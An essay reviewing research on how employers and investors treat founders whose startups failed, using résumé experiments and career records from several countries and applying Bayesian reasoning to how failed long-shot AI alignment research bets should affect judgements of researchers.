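# How failed startup founders fare afterwards, and what that suggests for failed bets in AI alignment research

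## What a failed bet says about the person who made it

When a researcher spends two years on a project that everyone involved knew would probably fail, and it fails, the next employer or funder has to decide how much to hold the failure against them. Employers and investors face the same decision about founders whose startups have closed. Economists have studied how they make it by sending out invented applications, following careers, and tracing who raises money a second time. AI alignment is too young to have many such records, so people in the field who wonder whether failing at an ambitious project harms a career, and whether it should, tend to look to startup founders.

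Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, without harmful side effects and under human control. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, which announced the first grants from a £27 million programme. The programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The assessors considered each team's capability as well as the merit of its idea, so the funding decisions were partly judgements about people from the start.

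Some alignment projects are long shots by their own leaders' estimate. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano (2026) explains why he went back to run the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He says most current alignment work tries to shape how models generalise from their training, stop them doing harm, or detect when they have gone wrong. He puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and he sees ARC as the backup. ARC plans to explain mechanically why a neural network behaves as it does, use the explanation to predict its behaviour in new situations, and train against the prediction. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the same agenda, describes real progress on estimating the average output of simple networks without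 sampling. The next step is to identify the structure that training builds into a network, and the account acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

If ARC falls short, it will be a failed research bet, meaning an honestly pursued project that had a low chance of a large result and did not produce it. The field already has other possible examples. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* reports that a Google DeepMind team published negative results on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's internal activity into readable parts, and made the method a lower priority.

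Startups are a natural comparison because most of them fail too, and their funders plan for it. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examines American companies that first received early-stage venture capital (money from funds that buy shares in young, risky firms) between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss for the investors. Only 6% returned more than five times the money invested, but they produced about half of all gross returns. The investors could not predict these outcomes well. At one large and successful venture firm, the scores partners gave companies when first investing had a correlation of just 0.1 with the eventual returns.

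Many founders also try again. *How Do Investors Evaluate Past Entrepreneurial Failure?* (Zunino, Dushnitsky and Van Praag, 2022) cites figures on founders who use equity crowdfunding, where members of the public buy small stakes in new companies online. One in six on the largest German platforms had started a company before, as had 47% in a European survey. Trying again with venture capital is rarer. *Financing The Next VC-Backed Startup* (Hebert, Tookes and Yimfor, 2024) found that 7.7% of American founders whose venture-backed company failed raised venture capital for another within five years, compared with 14.1% of those whose company succeeded.

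People working on AI alignment have noticed the parallel with startups. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post by an organiser of the research training programme MATS, suggests a "hits-based approach" to new research ideas. Hits-based grantmaking means funding many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few large successes make up for the rest. The essay *Playing in the dark* likewise recommends the attitude of an early-stage investor, on the grounds that the winners usually looked strange at the start. One commenter on the MATS organiser's post objected that AI safety lacks market forces, so it matters more that the people in charge have a sound view of the problem themselves. The difference is real, because researchers can disagree for years about whether an agenda has failed, whereas a startup that runs out of customers has failed by a test its founder does not control.

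### Success needs skill and luck together

A failed founder here means someone who started a company that closed, or that was sold without a gain for its investors. Studies define failure differently, even for companies. Plain Vanilla Games, maker of the mobile quiz game QuizUp, raised $40 million and then sold for $1.2 million. Zunino and colleagues count that as a failure because investors lost nearly everything. Hebert and colleagues would count a sale like it as a success in their main tests, which treat any acquisition that way.

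The case for going easy on failed founders rests on an asymmetry that Zunino and colleagues set out. They divide the causes of a company's fate into skill, meaning whatever the founder controls, and luck, meaning whatever lies beyond the founder's knowledge or control. Success takes both at once. Failure takes only the absence of one. An investor who meets a successful founder can therefore infer skill, but an investor who meets a failed one could be looking at an unskilled founder with bad luck, an unskilled founder with good luck, or a skilled founder with bad luck. Their term for such evidence is "noisy". If the investor also has independent and credible evidence of skill, only the last of those possibilities is left, and the failure should stop counting against the founder. (Their experiments with prospective crowdfunding investors suggest that people do reason roughly this way.)

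Their example of misfortune is Bluesmart, which raised $27 million and sold a popular suitcase with a built-in battery until airlines banned large lithium-ion batteries from the cabin after a terror alert in 2017. An earlier version of the paper, *Badge of Honor or Scarlet Letter?* (Zunino, van Praag and Dushnitsky, 2017), uses HomeHero, a site that matched families with carers. It closed after an unexpected federal rule obliged it to employ its carers, who had been independent contractors. Their example of a mistake is Plain Vanilla, whose founder said in a post-mortem (a written account of what a project tried and why it stopped) that the company had relied too heavily on the broadcaster NBC, which then cancelled the show they were making together.

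These labels are debatable. NBC's decision was outside the founder's control, and a harsher judge could say HomeHero should have seen the risk of depending on one reading of employment law. Most failures probably involve both bad luck and bad judgment, and the person telling the story chooses which to emphasize.

Research bets also depend on luck. Christiano says ARC's plan rests on two bets. He thinks it very likely that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, but he puts the chance that finding such explanations for neural networks is tractable at less than even. If it turns out to be intractable, the plan will fail even if ARC's researchers are able and do their work well.

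### How far one failure should move the estimate

The asymmetry shows which way a failed bet should change a probability, but not by how much. Calculating the amount requires Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. It compares how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The numbers below are illustrative; no study has measured them.

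If 200 people attempt a long shot, and 100 of them are able and 100 are not, a judge who knows nothing else about a candidate should put the chance that the candidate is able at 50%. Suppose the able succeed 20% of the time and the others 5%. Then 25 people succeed, 20 of them able, so learning that a candidate succeeded should raise the judge's estimate to 20 in 25, or 80%. Of the 175 who fail, 80 are able, so learning that a candidate failed should lower the estimate by about four points, to 80 in 175, or about 46%.

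Suppose the same 200 people each try a safe project instead, at which the able succeed 90% of the time and the others 60%. Only 50 people fail, and 10 of them are able. A single failure therefore lowers the estimated chance that a person is able from 50% to 20%.

| Project | Able succeed | Others succeed | Chance of being able, after success | Chance of being able, after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
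| Long shot | 20% | 5% | 80% | 46% |
| Safe project | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |

The result for long shots does not depend much on the 5%. Even if people who are not able never succeed, which is the strict form of the asymmetry, a failure lowers the estimated chance that a person is able only to 44%. The estimate cannot go lower, because four in five able people also fail. If an able team has a 10% chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals, the lowest possible estimate is 47%. The lower the chance of success that a well-informed judge would have given a project at the start, the less anyone can learn about the people from its failure.

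Repeated failures do add up, but slowly. If the attempts are independent, about eight failed long shots in a row bring a candidate down to the same 20% as one failed safe project.

All this assumes the judge knows the project was a long shot. A judge who mistakes it for a safe project will arrive at 20% instead of 46%, and one who can't tell and gives each possibility an even chance will arrive at 40%. In alignment, judges may well usually lack this knowledge. When Dan Braun posted a tribute on the forum LessWrong to people whose ambitious safety research had not succeeded, one commenter guessed that only a few dozen people are equipped to evaluate many such proposals seriously. A stated figure like Christiano's 10% helps because he published it before the result was in. An estimate that appears only after the failure deserves less trust, because by then the researcher has a strong reason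 to say the odds were poor.

The arithmetic also leaves out the choice of project. Braun wanted to honour even work that many others could see at the time would not succeed, so long as it was unlikely to do active harm. Another commenter wished he had included only directions that people could be glad in advance someone was pursuing. I think failing at a project that nobody could have completed is no evidence about a person's skill in carrying out research, but choosing it may be evidence about their judgement, and employers care about both.

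Misreading failed long shots is unfair to the people who took them, and Kerr and colleagues point out that a stigma of failure can also stop people from running worthwhile preliminary tests. They describe a project that costs $110 and has one chance in 100 of being worth $10,000, so that on average it loses $10. A preliminary test comes out well one time in ten, and a project that passes then has a 10% chance of working, which makes it worth $890 on average. The test is therefore worth running at any price below $89, although nine tests in ten will come out badly. If each bad result cost the person responsible the equivalent of $100 in lost prospects, the expected loss of $90 would exceed the $89 gain.

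### Three questions to keep apart

Stigma of failure means judging a person less able, or offering them worse terms, because a past project failed. How much of it we measure depends heavily on whom we compare failed founders with. In the long-shot example, a fair judge rates the successful candidate at 80% and the failed one at 46%, so a gap between successful and failed founders does not show that anyone is being unreasonable. The gap between the failed candidate and one who never tried should be only four points. If employers or investors see a much wider gap, they are either misjudging the project's initial odds or reacting to the label of failure.

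Employers might instead be penalising people for leaving the usual career path, whether or not the venture failed. A founder penalty exists when employers treat an applicant with founding experience worse than an otherwise equal applicant without it. They might expect a former founder to be restless or out of practice at working for somebody else, and those worries also apply to founders who succeeded. Better information about why a project failed would help reduce the stigma of failure, but it would do little for an alignment researcher whose real handicap was two years away from work that employers recognise.

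People who fail at long shots may have differed from other people before they tried, which economists call selection. *Failing Just Fine* (2023), a working paper from the Philadelphia Fed, found that future founders of venture-backed companies were already ahead of comparable graduates before they founded anything. Selection can completely hide a penalty for failure. If 60% of people who attempt long shots are able, compared with 50% of candidates in general, then 56% of those who fail are still able, and a fair employer should prefer them to the average applicant. Their careers could look healthy even if employers marked every one of them down for failing. Résumé experiments avoid this problem because the researchers invent the applicants' histories. They send employers applications that differ in one respect and count the callbacks, or positive replies.

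## An experiment that sent employers 2,400 applications

Most résumé experiments on founders compare former founders with people who never started a company. A recruiter may assume that a former founder applying for a job ran a company that failed, so the comparison mixes the founder penalty with any stigma of failure. Botelho and Chang (2023), in *The Evaluation of Founder Failure and Success by Hiring Firms*, tried to separate the two. They invented one founder whose startup had failed and another whose startup had succeeded, and compared both with an applicant who had never founded a company.

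*How Much is the Experience of Female Founders Worth*, from Smith School of Business, describes an experiment in which researchers applied for 2,400 software engineering jobs in Austin, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco. They invented three early-career applicants and randomly assigned which one each employer saw. Two had been technical co-founders, and the third had been an employee of a tech startup. Their skills and education were similar. Since the non-founder also came from a startup, a preference for famous employers can't easily explain the results.

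Botelho and Chang registered their question and design in advance, so they could not choose a hypothesis to suit the data. Chang told Moser, in *Interview with IOM Best Entrepreneurship Paper Award*, that she spent eight to ten hours a day for a month and a half submitting applications, while Botelho checked 36 email accounts every day for replies.

Non-founders got callbacks from 24% of their applications, failed founders from 16.2% and successful founders from 10.9%, according to the blog post *Are Founders Discriminated Against If They Look For Jobs?* Non-founders therefore needed about four applications per callback, failed founders about six and successful founders about nine. If the three groups were of similar size, the gap between failed and successful founders is about three times its standard error (how far chance typically moves such a figure), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

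Press reports usually quote two percentages from the experiment, and they are easy to confuse. The first is that founders, failed and successful combined, received 43% fewer callbacks than non-founders (13.6% versus 24%). The second is that successful founders received 33% fewer callbacks than failed ones (10.9% versus 16.2%). Neither figure compares failed founders alone with non-founders. Failed founders' callback rate was 8 percentage points below that of non-founders, or about a third lower. Successful founders' rate was 13 points below, or more than half lower.

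The appendix by Botelho and Chang also splits the employers by age. Adding up its estimates gives these approximate callback rates:

| Employer | Non-founder | Failed founder | Successful founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than ten years old | 23% | 14% | 7% |
| Ten years old or younger | 25% | 19% | 16% |

Botelho and Chang's weakest result is that the founder penalty comes mainly from older firms. Younger firms also called founders back less often than non-founders. The penalty at younger firms was 3 points smaller for failed founders, with a standard error of 4 points, and 7 points smaller for successful founders, which is statistically significant only by a lenient test. A founder who applies only to young companies may do better, but the evidence is too weak to be sure.

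### Why success could count against an applicant

The recruiters ranked the successful founder last, although anyone judging only ability would have ranked that founder first. Botelho and Chang infer that doubts about ability cannot be the main reason for the founder penalty, since success ought to settle them. They think recruiters worry more about fit (whether a person will settle into a role and take direction) and commitment (whether the person will stay).

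Their interviews with 20 recruiters support this. The recruiters agreed that founders have admirable qualities, but expected them to get bored and leave to start another company, perhaps taking colleagues with them. Some had seen this happen. Employers judge recruiters partly on how long their hires stay, so hiring a founder who soon leaves reflects badly on the recruiter. The recruiters did not think badly of founders for having failed, and hoped the failure would discourage them from trying again.

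That would explain why failed founders did better than successful ones. The recruiters preferred failed founders because they seemed less likely to start another company, not because they had attempted something hard.

In *Entrepreneurs not wanted*, Waddingham and Zachary (2023) describe similar worries from their survey of more than 700 hiring professionals. Former business owners were less likely to get interviews whether they had sold their business or closed it. One recruiter treated any wish to start a business as a red flag, because the firm invests so much in each hire. Another said former owners were used to making all the decisions. The penalty was smaller for jobs with a lot of autonomy, such as business development, than for jobs with many rules, such as legal compliance. If recruiters mainly doubted founders' general ability, the amount of autonomy in the job should matter much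 less.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

The ranking shows that something about success put recruiters off, but failure may also have hurt applicants' chances. Suppose recruiters took 4 points off any founder's callback rate, another 4 for failure, and another 9 for the risk that a successful founder would leave. The totals would be 8 points for failed founders and 13 for successful ones, as in the experiment. They would be the same if recruiters took 8 points off every founder, nothing more for failure, and another 5 for success. The experiment measured only two gaps, so it cannot separate the three causes. Unless recruiters otherwise favour founders, the stigma of failure could account for anything from none to all of the 8 points. The interviews suggest a figure near the low end, although people do not always know or admit why they rejected somebody.

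Recruiters might also have considered successful founders overqualified for entry-level jobs. Botelho and Chang checked this by sending 400 more applications, for mid-level jobs, from a successful founder and a non-founder, both men. The founder's callback rate was less than half the non-founder's, about the same ratio as in the main experiment. This makes overqualification a less likely explanation, but a mid-level engineering job is still a large step down from running a company. A recruiter could reasonably wonder why a successful founder wanted it, or expect the founder to turn down the salary.

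A third possibility is that recruiters doubted the founders' programming ability. People who run a company spend time on hiring, sales and raising money, and the better the company does, the less time they may have left for programming. A recruiter could believe that a successful founder is very able and still expect them to program less well than someone who has written code full time. Describing the founders as technical co-founders would have reduced this doubt but not removed it. A doubt about skill would produce the same ranking as a doubt about commitment.

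Applicants can answer doubts about their programming with a test or a code sample, but they have no comparable way to prove that they intend to stay for five years.

Kacperczyk and Younkin (2022), in *A Founding Penalty*, tested the fit-and-commitment explanation more directly. After running their own résumé experiment, they showed recruiters the CVs of founders and non-founders and asked them to rate each person, including on whether the candidate was a team player and would be easy to manage. According to London Business School's *The founding penalty*, former founders scored worse in every case, and the survey confirmed that employers thought them less committed. Asking about these qualities may have prompted recruiters to think about them, so the ratings are better evidence that recruiters have these worries than that the worries cause all of the penalty.

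### The penalty in other jobs and countries

Another experiment also found a founder penalty. In *Self-employed But Looking*, Koellinger, Mell and colleagues (2015) answered British vacancies in human resource management with two applications each, one from a former entrepreneur and one from an equally qualified person who had not been self-employed. The entrepreneurs systematically received fewer responses. Because both applications went to the same vacancy, differences between employers cannot explain the result.

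Economists studying why people remain self-employed often use the wages of similar employees to estimate what a self-employed person could earn as an employee. Koellinger and colleagues argue that if employers are reluctant to interview the self-employed, this estimate is probably too high, and some people who seem to be giving up a good salary for independence may not be able to get one.

In the United States, Kacperczyk and Younkin sent more than 1,200 applications for marketing and human resources jobs at medium and large companies in 12 cities. Half of the applicants had founded a company with a few other employees, which kept recruiters from taking them for freelancers. Founding a company reduced the chance of an interview by 35%.

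The experiment found a penalty for male founders but no comparable penalty for women. Among founders, 13% of women received a callback, compared with 7% of men. Kacperczyk's explanation is that employers tend not to see women as serious entrepreneurs, and assume that a woman who started a business did so to fit work around a family and would happily return to a normal job. If this is right, it supports the idea that employers worry about founders' commitment, because the penalty disappears for the group they least expect to found another company.

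But the evidence on gender is mixed. Botelho and Chang found no significant difference between men and women in any of their three groups. They suggest that high demand for software engineers may have helped women, and some of their recruiters described clients who asked specifically for women. Their experiment could also have missed a moderate difference, because their estimate that the penalty for failed founders was 4 points smaller for women than for men had a standard error of 4 points. Kacperczyk and Younkin's contrast is based on few replies. If half of their founders were women, the callback rates of 13% and 7% amount to roughly 40 and 20 callbacks. Neither experiment is precise enough to establish that women avoid the penalty.

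The largest of these experiments took place in Russia. Asanov and Mavlikeeva (2026), in *Is Self-employment a Career Trap?*, sent out more than 8,000 invented résumés. These were identical except for the applicant's work history (self-employed or employed by a company) and name (Slavic-sounding or suggesting an ethnic minority), both assigned at random. The self-employed applicants received fewer callbacks across industries and skill groups. The penalty was concentrated among associate professionals (technicians and similar staff who rank below managers and full professionals), for whom self-employment reduced callbacks by 28%.

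Asanov and Mavlikeeva think skills are part of the explanation. Someone who works alone has to do a little of everything, which is good preparation for managing but leaves less time to develop the expertise a specialist post needs. They also find signs that employers expected the self-employed to behave in ways poorly suited to associate posts, so the results support both the skills explanation and the one based on fit.

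Self-employment covers much more than startups, and a Russian technician who worked alone for some years has little in common with the co-founder of an American software company. The experiment is still useful here because it suggests that the penalty depends on the job, and may be much smaller for jobs that reward broad experience. In the 2025 working paper, Asanov and Mavlikeeva also reported that the penalty grew with the length of self-employment. Waddingham and Zachary found the same for former business owners in the United States. Specialist skills have more time to fade during a longer spell of self-employment, but employers may also take it as a sign that the applicant likes independence, so this pattern doesn't show which of the two explanations is right either.

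### Who reads the application

Some recruiters barely penalise founders. Ding, Lee and Shapiro (2023), in *Are entrepreneurs penalized during job searches?*, recruited 275 American managers who had hired people for managerial posts. Each manager read four résumés for a job coordinating a company's global initiatives and chose the best candidate. Two candidates had most recently been founders and two had been executives, such as a chief operating officer. To make the résumés comparable, Ding and colleagues started with those of 95 real MBA graduates, disguised them, had 335 students judge which were most alike, and used the four closest. Each résumé named the same company whether it presented the candidate as a founder or an executive, so an unfamiliar employer could not explain the managers' choices.

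Founders were 23% to 29% less likely to be the first choice, depending on the statistical method. The gap is smaller than it sounds. Each set had two founders and two executives, so managers with no preference would have chosen a founder half the time. The published estimates imply that these managers did so about 44% of the time.

Most of that shortfall came from a quarter of the managers. Ding and colleagues asked the managers how strongly they had considered starting a company. Among the 68 who answered "not at all", founders had 60% lower odds of being chosen and were the first choice about a third of the time. The managers who had considered it at least modestly chose a founder about 47% of the time, and the penalty was not statistically significant in any of their three groups.

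The size of the recruiter's firm also mattered. Among managers who had thought of founding a company, those at firms with fewer than 1,000 employees showed no penalty against founders. Those at larger firms still rated founders lower, especially at firms with more than 5,000 employees. Ding and colleagues suggest that recruiters in large organisations have less say and must look for people who will fit a more rigid structure.

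A Rutgers-led study by Feng, Wang, Huang and colleagues, summarised in *Study reveals hiring bias against former business owners* (2024), reached a similar conclusion. The researchers gave 219 people with corporate recruiting experience a job description and three résumés with nearly identical qualifications, some belonging to former business owners. The recruiters were less likely to recommend the former owners, and the result was much the same before and after the pandemic. Women, people who had recently joined their firm, and people who had been entrepreneurs themselves were more open to former owners than other recruiters were.

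Both studies suggest that familiarity with starting a company affects how recruiters judge former founders. A recruiter who has started a company, or seriously considered it, may better understand what the work involved and be less inclined to see it as a sign of trouble. But recruiters' ambitions and careers weren't randomly assigned, and people who want to found companies may differ from other managers in many ways, including the kind of employee they need. The participants also knew they were in a study and would never have to work with the person they chose. Replacing one recruiter with another might therefore help founders less than the figures suggest.

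### After the first screen

All these experiments stop at or before the interview. *Towards Evidence-Based Tech Hiring Pipelines* (Brown and Vaishampayan, 2025) describes hiring a software engineer as a process that usually takes several steps, including a résumé screen and technical interviews. A founder who passes the screen can show technical skill and explain the career change, which an invented applicant never gets to do. Fortune (2024) interviewed Nistha Dube, who had given up her plans for a content creation business to work in education. She regularly had to explain parts of her résumé to sceptical recruiters, including why she was giving up those plans for a job.

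Founders would have to do much better than non-founders at interview to make up for the lost callbacks. On Botelho and Chang's figures, to get as many offers per application as a non-founder, a failed founder would need to turn callbacks into offers about one and a half times as often, and a successful founder more than twice as often. No experiment here shows whether founders do that well.

Many people also avoid the screen through referrals, which Botelho told Moser are common, especially among older workers. Botelho advised former founders to use their networks. A founder has usually met investors, customers and other founders, some of whom may be hiring or know somebody who is. A friend inside the company can vouch for the qualities recruiters doubt, such as the ability to work well with others. Recruiters still have some influence over referred candidates, though. Botelho's friends in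 human resources told him they could stop almost any application unless someone very senior insisted on the hire.

Chief executives often say they want entrepreneurial employees, and Botelho thinks they might react well to founders if they read the applications themselves. Chang sees a conflict of incentives, since an executive may want new ideas while a recruiter is trying to avoid an early resignation. The invented applicants were recent graduates who had founded one company, and Botelho pointed out that a 45-year-old, or someone who had founded three companies, could get a different response. The jobs were also junior engineering roles, so the experiment provides little evidence about how employers treat a former founder who applies to run a department.

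The penalty may also depend on the job market. Botelho and Chang submitted their paper in April 2020, so the applications went out before then, when American employers were short of software engineers. The penalty could be larger when employers have many good applicants for each post, because they can more easily turn away anyone who looks unusual.

Unlike the invented applicants, real founders can also describe themselves as engineers instead of co-founders, apply to firms that like founders, or wait for the right job if they have savings. The Philadelphia Fed's researchers found that founders of venture-backed companies tend to start out ahead of their peers, whereas the invented applicants were equal on paper. Someone with a better record than most applicants can lose a third of their callbacks and still get a good job.

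## The jobs founders get after their company fails

Unlike résumé experiments, career records show which jobs people took and sometimes what they earned. In one of the most detailed studies, American founders who had raised venture capital moved into more senior jobs afterwards, even when their companies had failed. In another, however, Belgian business owners who returned to employment earned about a quarter less than similar employees and had not caught up five years later.

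The American study is *Failing Just Fine*, by Natee Amornsiripanitch, Paul Gompers and three co-authors. They matched a database of venture capital investments with résumés from a professional networking site, which gave them 12,043 founders who listed a job both before and after their company. People sometimes accept lower pay for work they care about, so the researchers ranked jobs mainly by seniority. They measured a job title's seniority by the median number of years after college that people took to first reach it, within a given industry and size of firm.

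At the largest IT firms, for example, a software engineer has a seniority of 5 years, a lead software engineer 12 and a chief executive 21. A software engineer who becomes a lead gains seven years of seniority, however long that took, and one who stays in the same job for 20 years remains at 5. The average career levels off at about 12, and the founders were already close to 15 before they started their companies.

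| What became of the company | Founders | Seniority of job before | Seniority of job after | Gain | Lead over matched peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 1,638 | 15.4 | 18.9 | 3.48 | 3.9 |
| Failed | 6,876 | 14.7 | 17.2 | 2.47 | 2.9 |
| Still active when the founder left | 3,448 | 14.5 | 16.3 | 1.79 | 2.7 |

A company counts as failed in these figures if it went out of business, sold for less than its investors had put in, or was still private but had raised no money for three years. A company counts as a success if it went public or sold for more than they had put in.

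Founders whose companies failed had spent an average of 4.6 years on them, and might have been promoted in that time had they stayed in their old jobs. To account for this, the last column of the table compares each founder with people who had graduated from a similar college within two years of the founder, had held an equally senior job early on, and were at the same level in the same industry just before the founder left to start the company. Founders with such a match rose from a seniority of about 14 to 17.5 in their next job, while their peers reached 14.5 over the same period. The failed founders ended up 2.9 years more senior than their peers, with estimated pay about 20% higher.

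Failed founders still took jobs that were 1.4 to 1.7 years less senior than those successful founders took, with estimated pay 4% to 7% lower. The true effect of failure may be larger, since a founder who has just sold a company can afford to choose an easier or more interesting job over a more senior one.

The founders who left companies that were still active gained the least. Their estimated pay fell from about $128,000 to $122,000, though the paper describes this as a rise. Some may have left after losing an argument with their investors or co-founders, and as a group they had spent only 3.5 years at their companies. Founders of failed companies did better than they did, so the failure itself can't have hurt very much.

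### How the American figures could mislead

The researchers estimated pay by giving each job the median wage for its occupation and industry, using data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A failed founder who became chief executive of a company with ten employees would be assigned the median pay of chief executives in that industry, whatever the company paid. The 20% difference reflects the occupations that founders and their peers entered, and the difference in actual pay could be larger or smaller.

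Seniority is also hard to judge from job titles. The founders' most common next title was chief executive, which 12.7% took, compared with 7.6% who held it in the job before founding. The seniority measure adjusts for firm size, but only in five broad bands, and the researchers note that most people who reach senior titles quickly are self-employed or run small firms of their own. Some of the new chief executives may therefore have been running another small company.

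The study excludes founders who listed no later job, a little over one in ten of those whose companies had failed or been sold. If most of them could not find work, the average gain is too high, but there are too few of them to account for all of it. To cancel a gain of 2.47 years among the other nine-tenths, each excluded founder would have had to lose about 22 years of seniority, which is more than the average founder had. Founders with no résumé in the data are a bigger worry. The researchers found résumés for 33,130 of roughly 55,000 founders. They report that the rest looked similar on the characteristics they could check, but they could not check how those founders' careers turned out.

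The definition of failure probably also makes the failed group look better than it should. It includes companies that have raised nothing for three years, but such a company may be profitable and not need more money. Its founders have not failed in the ordinary sense, and employers would have no reason to think they had.

The hardest problem is selection. If two vice presidents are the same age and at the same level in the same industry, and one persuades a venture capital firm to invest $3 million in her idea, she is probably more persuasive or better connected than the other. She might have risen faster even if she had stayed. Matching people by résumé doesn't remove such differences. The researchers accept this and call their results suggestive correlations, yet they conclude that founders of venture-backed companies face no apparent risk to their future earnings. That conclusion is too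 strong, because some founders could have large losses even if founders gain on average, and the comparison leaves out any salary they gave up while running the company.

These findings are consistent with Botelho and Chang's résumé experiment because the jobs were different. Only 78 of the founders in *Failing Just Fine*, or 0.7%, took a job titled software engineer straight after their company. Far more became vice presidents, directors or chief technology officers, and many of them may have skipped a recruiter's first screen.

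### Belgian business owners who went back to employment

*The long-term consequences of entrepreneurship* (Mahieu, Melillo and Thompson, 2022) uses records of what people actually earned, which the American researchers lacked. The records come from Belgium's social security institutions, which log everyone's employment and income each quarter. Mahieu and his co-authors started with people aged 22 to 49 who had full-time jobs in early 2004, and identified those who later spent at least one quarter living entirely on income from self-employment. They matched each of these people with an employee who never left but had looked equally likely to, judging by personal characteristics, job, wage and recent wage growth.

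Most of the people who became self-employed stayed self-employed until the records ended in 2016. About 30% returned to a job. Mahieu and colleagues excluded those who went back to their old employer, which left a sample of 16,542 former owners and matched employees.

One year after returning to employment, former owners earned 36% less per quarter than they would have been expected to earn had they never left. After five years the gap was still 27%. Mahieu and colleagues stress how little the former owners recovered, though narrowing the gap by nine percentage points is still some recovery.

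About 60% of the gap came from shorter working hours and 40% from lower hourly pay, though the split was closer to even by the fifth year. The distinction matters because a person who chooses to work less gains free time in return for the lost income, unlike someone who is paid less for the same hours.

### Did they choose to earn less?

Mahieu and colleagues think the former owners chose the shorter hours. A former owner's hours on returning were a poor predictor of their hours five years later, whereas short hours forced on people by employers should have persisted. An initial shortfall in hours that was 10% larger went with a shortfall only about 1% larger after five years, so hours seem to have been fairly easy to change. A low starting wage tended to last. An initial shortfall in the rate of pay that was 10% larger went with one nearly 6% larger after five years, and moving to a different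 employer did not help.

They also looked at three habits that suggest a preference for flexibility: taking part-time or temporary contracts, running a business alongside a job, and changing employers often. Once they allowed for these, the gap in hours after five years shrank to 3%, while the gap in the rate of pay stayed at about 11%. This test is weaker than it looks, because a part-time contract is almost the same as short hours, so allowing for one is bound to remove much of the other, whether or not the person wanted to work part time. People also take temporary contracts because nobody has offered them a permanent one.

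The 27% is less alarming because it counts only wages, and almost 60% of the former owners were still registered as self-employed when they started their new job. Someone who worked three days a week for an employer and two for themselves would appear to have lost a large part of their income, even though some of it was coming from self-employment.

The lower rate of pay is harder to explain as a choice. It doesn't seem to be the result of careers that were already going badly. The former owners' earnings did begin to slip about three years before they left, but the later gap in pay was just as large when Mahieu and colleagues excluded the lowest-paid quarter. Changing employer doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since employees in the comparison group who changed jobs caught up within two years and eventually earned more than those who stayed. Changing industry also did not account for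 it.

Mahieu and colleagues conclude that employers were disappointed in these applicants. They argue that employers expect a well-paid manager's business to do well, so they see the manager's return to employment as a bad sign. Employers expect less when someone on a modest wage starts a business, so that person's return does less to lower their opinion. The data fit this explanation. People who had earned above the median before leaving had a larger pay penalty than those who had earned below it. Among the highly paid, the penalty was largest for those whose businesses had earned little, and those whose businesses had done well mostly avoided it. SKEMA Business School's *Experimenting with a career as an entrepreneur can cost you money*, a summary for general readers, puts the loss at around 16% for people who had earned more than €6,000 before tax.

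The pay gap was also smaller for people who returned at a younger age. Five years after returning, the gap in the rate of pay was 8% for those who came back before the age of 35, about 13% for those between 35 and 45, and 17% for those who were older. Young people have short track records, so employers have less to compare the failure with, and may see a short-lived business as a normal way for someone to find out what they are good at.

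These findings fit the earlier arithmetic on long shots and safe projects, in which failure is most informative when success had seemed likely. But the evidence is indirect, because the Belgian records do not give the reason a business ended, and an employer would seldom see its accounts. A former owner whose business made little money also has less in savings and may have to accept the first job offer. Since low starting wages tended to last, accepting that offer in a hurry could produce much of the same pattern even if no employer thought badly of the applicant.

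### Evidence from the United States and Denmark

In some places, ordinary self-employment does not seem to lower later pay. Gustavo Manso, a finance professor at Berkeley, studied the earnings of more than 5,000 Americans over three decades. Alsever (2016) reports in *The Unexpected Payoff of Failure* that people who gave up self-employment within two years earned no less in their next job than people who had never tried it. Those who had lasted longer later earned 10% to 20% more than their peers.

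Manso treats self-employment as an experiment that people can abandon with little loss. On average, people earn less while running a business than they would in a job, but most of those who are doing badly realize it and leave. According to Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur's Livelihood If Failing in Business?*, almost 52% of self-employment spells ended within two years. Studies that measure only what the self-employed earn at a given moment miss the value of being able to return to a job.

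Manso used the length of a spell as a guide to how well it went, but this is a very rough measure. Someone may close a business after a year because a good job offer arrived, or keep a failing one going for a decade out of pride. The premium for longer spells may also be partly a reward for success. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, pointed out that there is no distinction in the data between opening a corner shop and launching an ambitious startup.

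Manso's data and the Belgian data both cover ordinary self-employed people, few of whom would have had venture capital. Venture funding therefore cannot explain why the Americans who soon gave up lost nothing while the Belgians lost a good deal. Mahieu and colleagues suggest that employers worry more about productivity and fit where workers are hard to dismiss and seldom change jobs, as in Belgium. Closing a business there is also expensive, which may mean that only owners in serious trouble do it.

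Danish data support the Belgian finding on age. Mérida and Rocha (2021), in *It's about Time*, followed a large sample of university graduates for fifteen years. Those who ran a business early in their careers later earned higher wages than graduates who never ran one, while those who ran one late earned significantly lower wages in the long run. Selection may explain some of the gap, since a graduate who starts a company at 26 has usually turned down other options, while some people who start one at 50 have just lost a job.

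*Do Startup Employees Earn More in the Long Run?* (Sorenson, Dahl and colleagues, 2021) looked at the people founders hire in Denmark. It found that those who joined a firm no more than four years old earned about 17% less over the next decade than people who joined large, established firms. Nearly half of the difference arose because startups hired people who would have earned less anywhere. The rest depended on the startup's size when they joined. Those who joined before it had 50 staff earned 10% to 15% less over the decade than similar people, and those who joined later earned 2% to 4% more.

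Sorenson and colleagues trace the loss to two causes. Small startups often fail, so their employees spend more time unemployed, which lowers their income at once and slows its growth later. Employees who leave a small startup also tend to move to another small firm and rarely to the large employers that pay more. Neither cause depends on anyone holding the company's failure against them. Early employees share much of a startup's risk without the title of founder, and apparently without the career benefits that venture-backed founders get.

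### Venture funding as a credential

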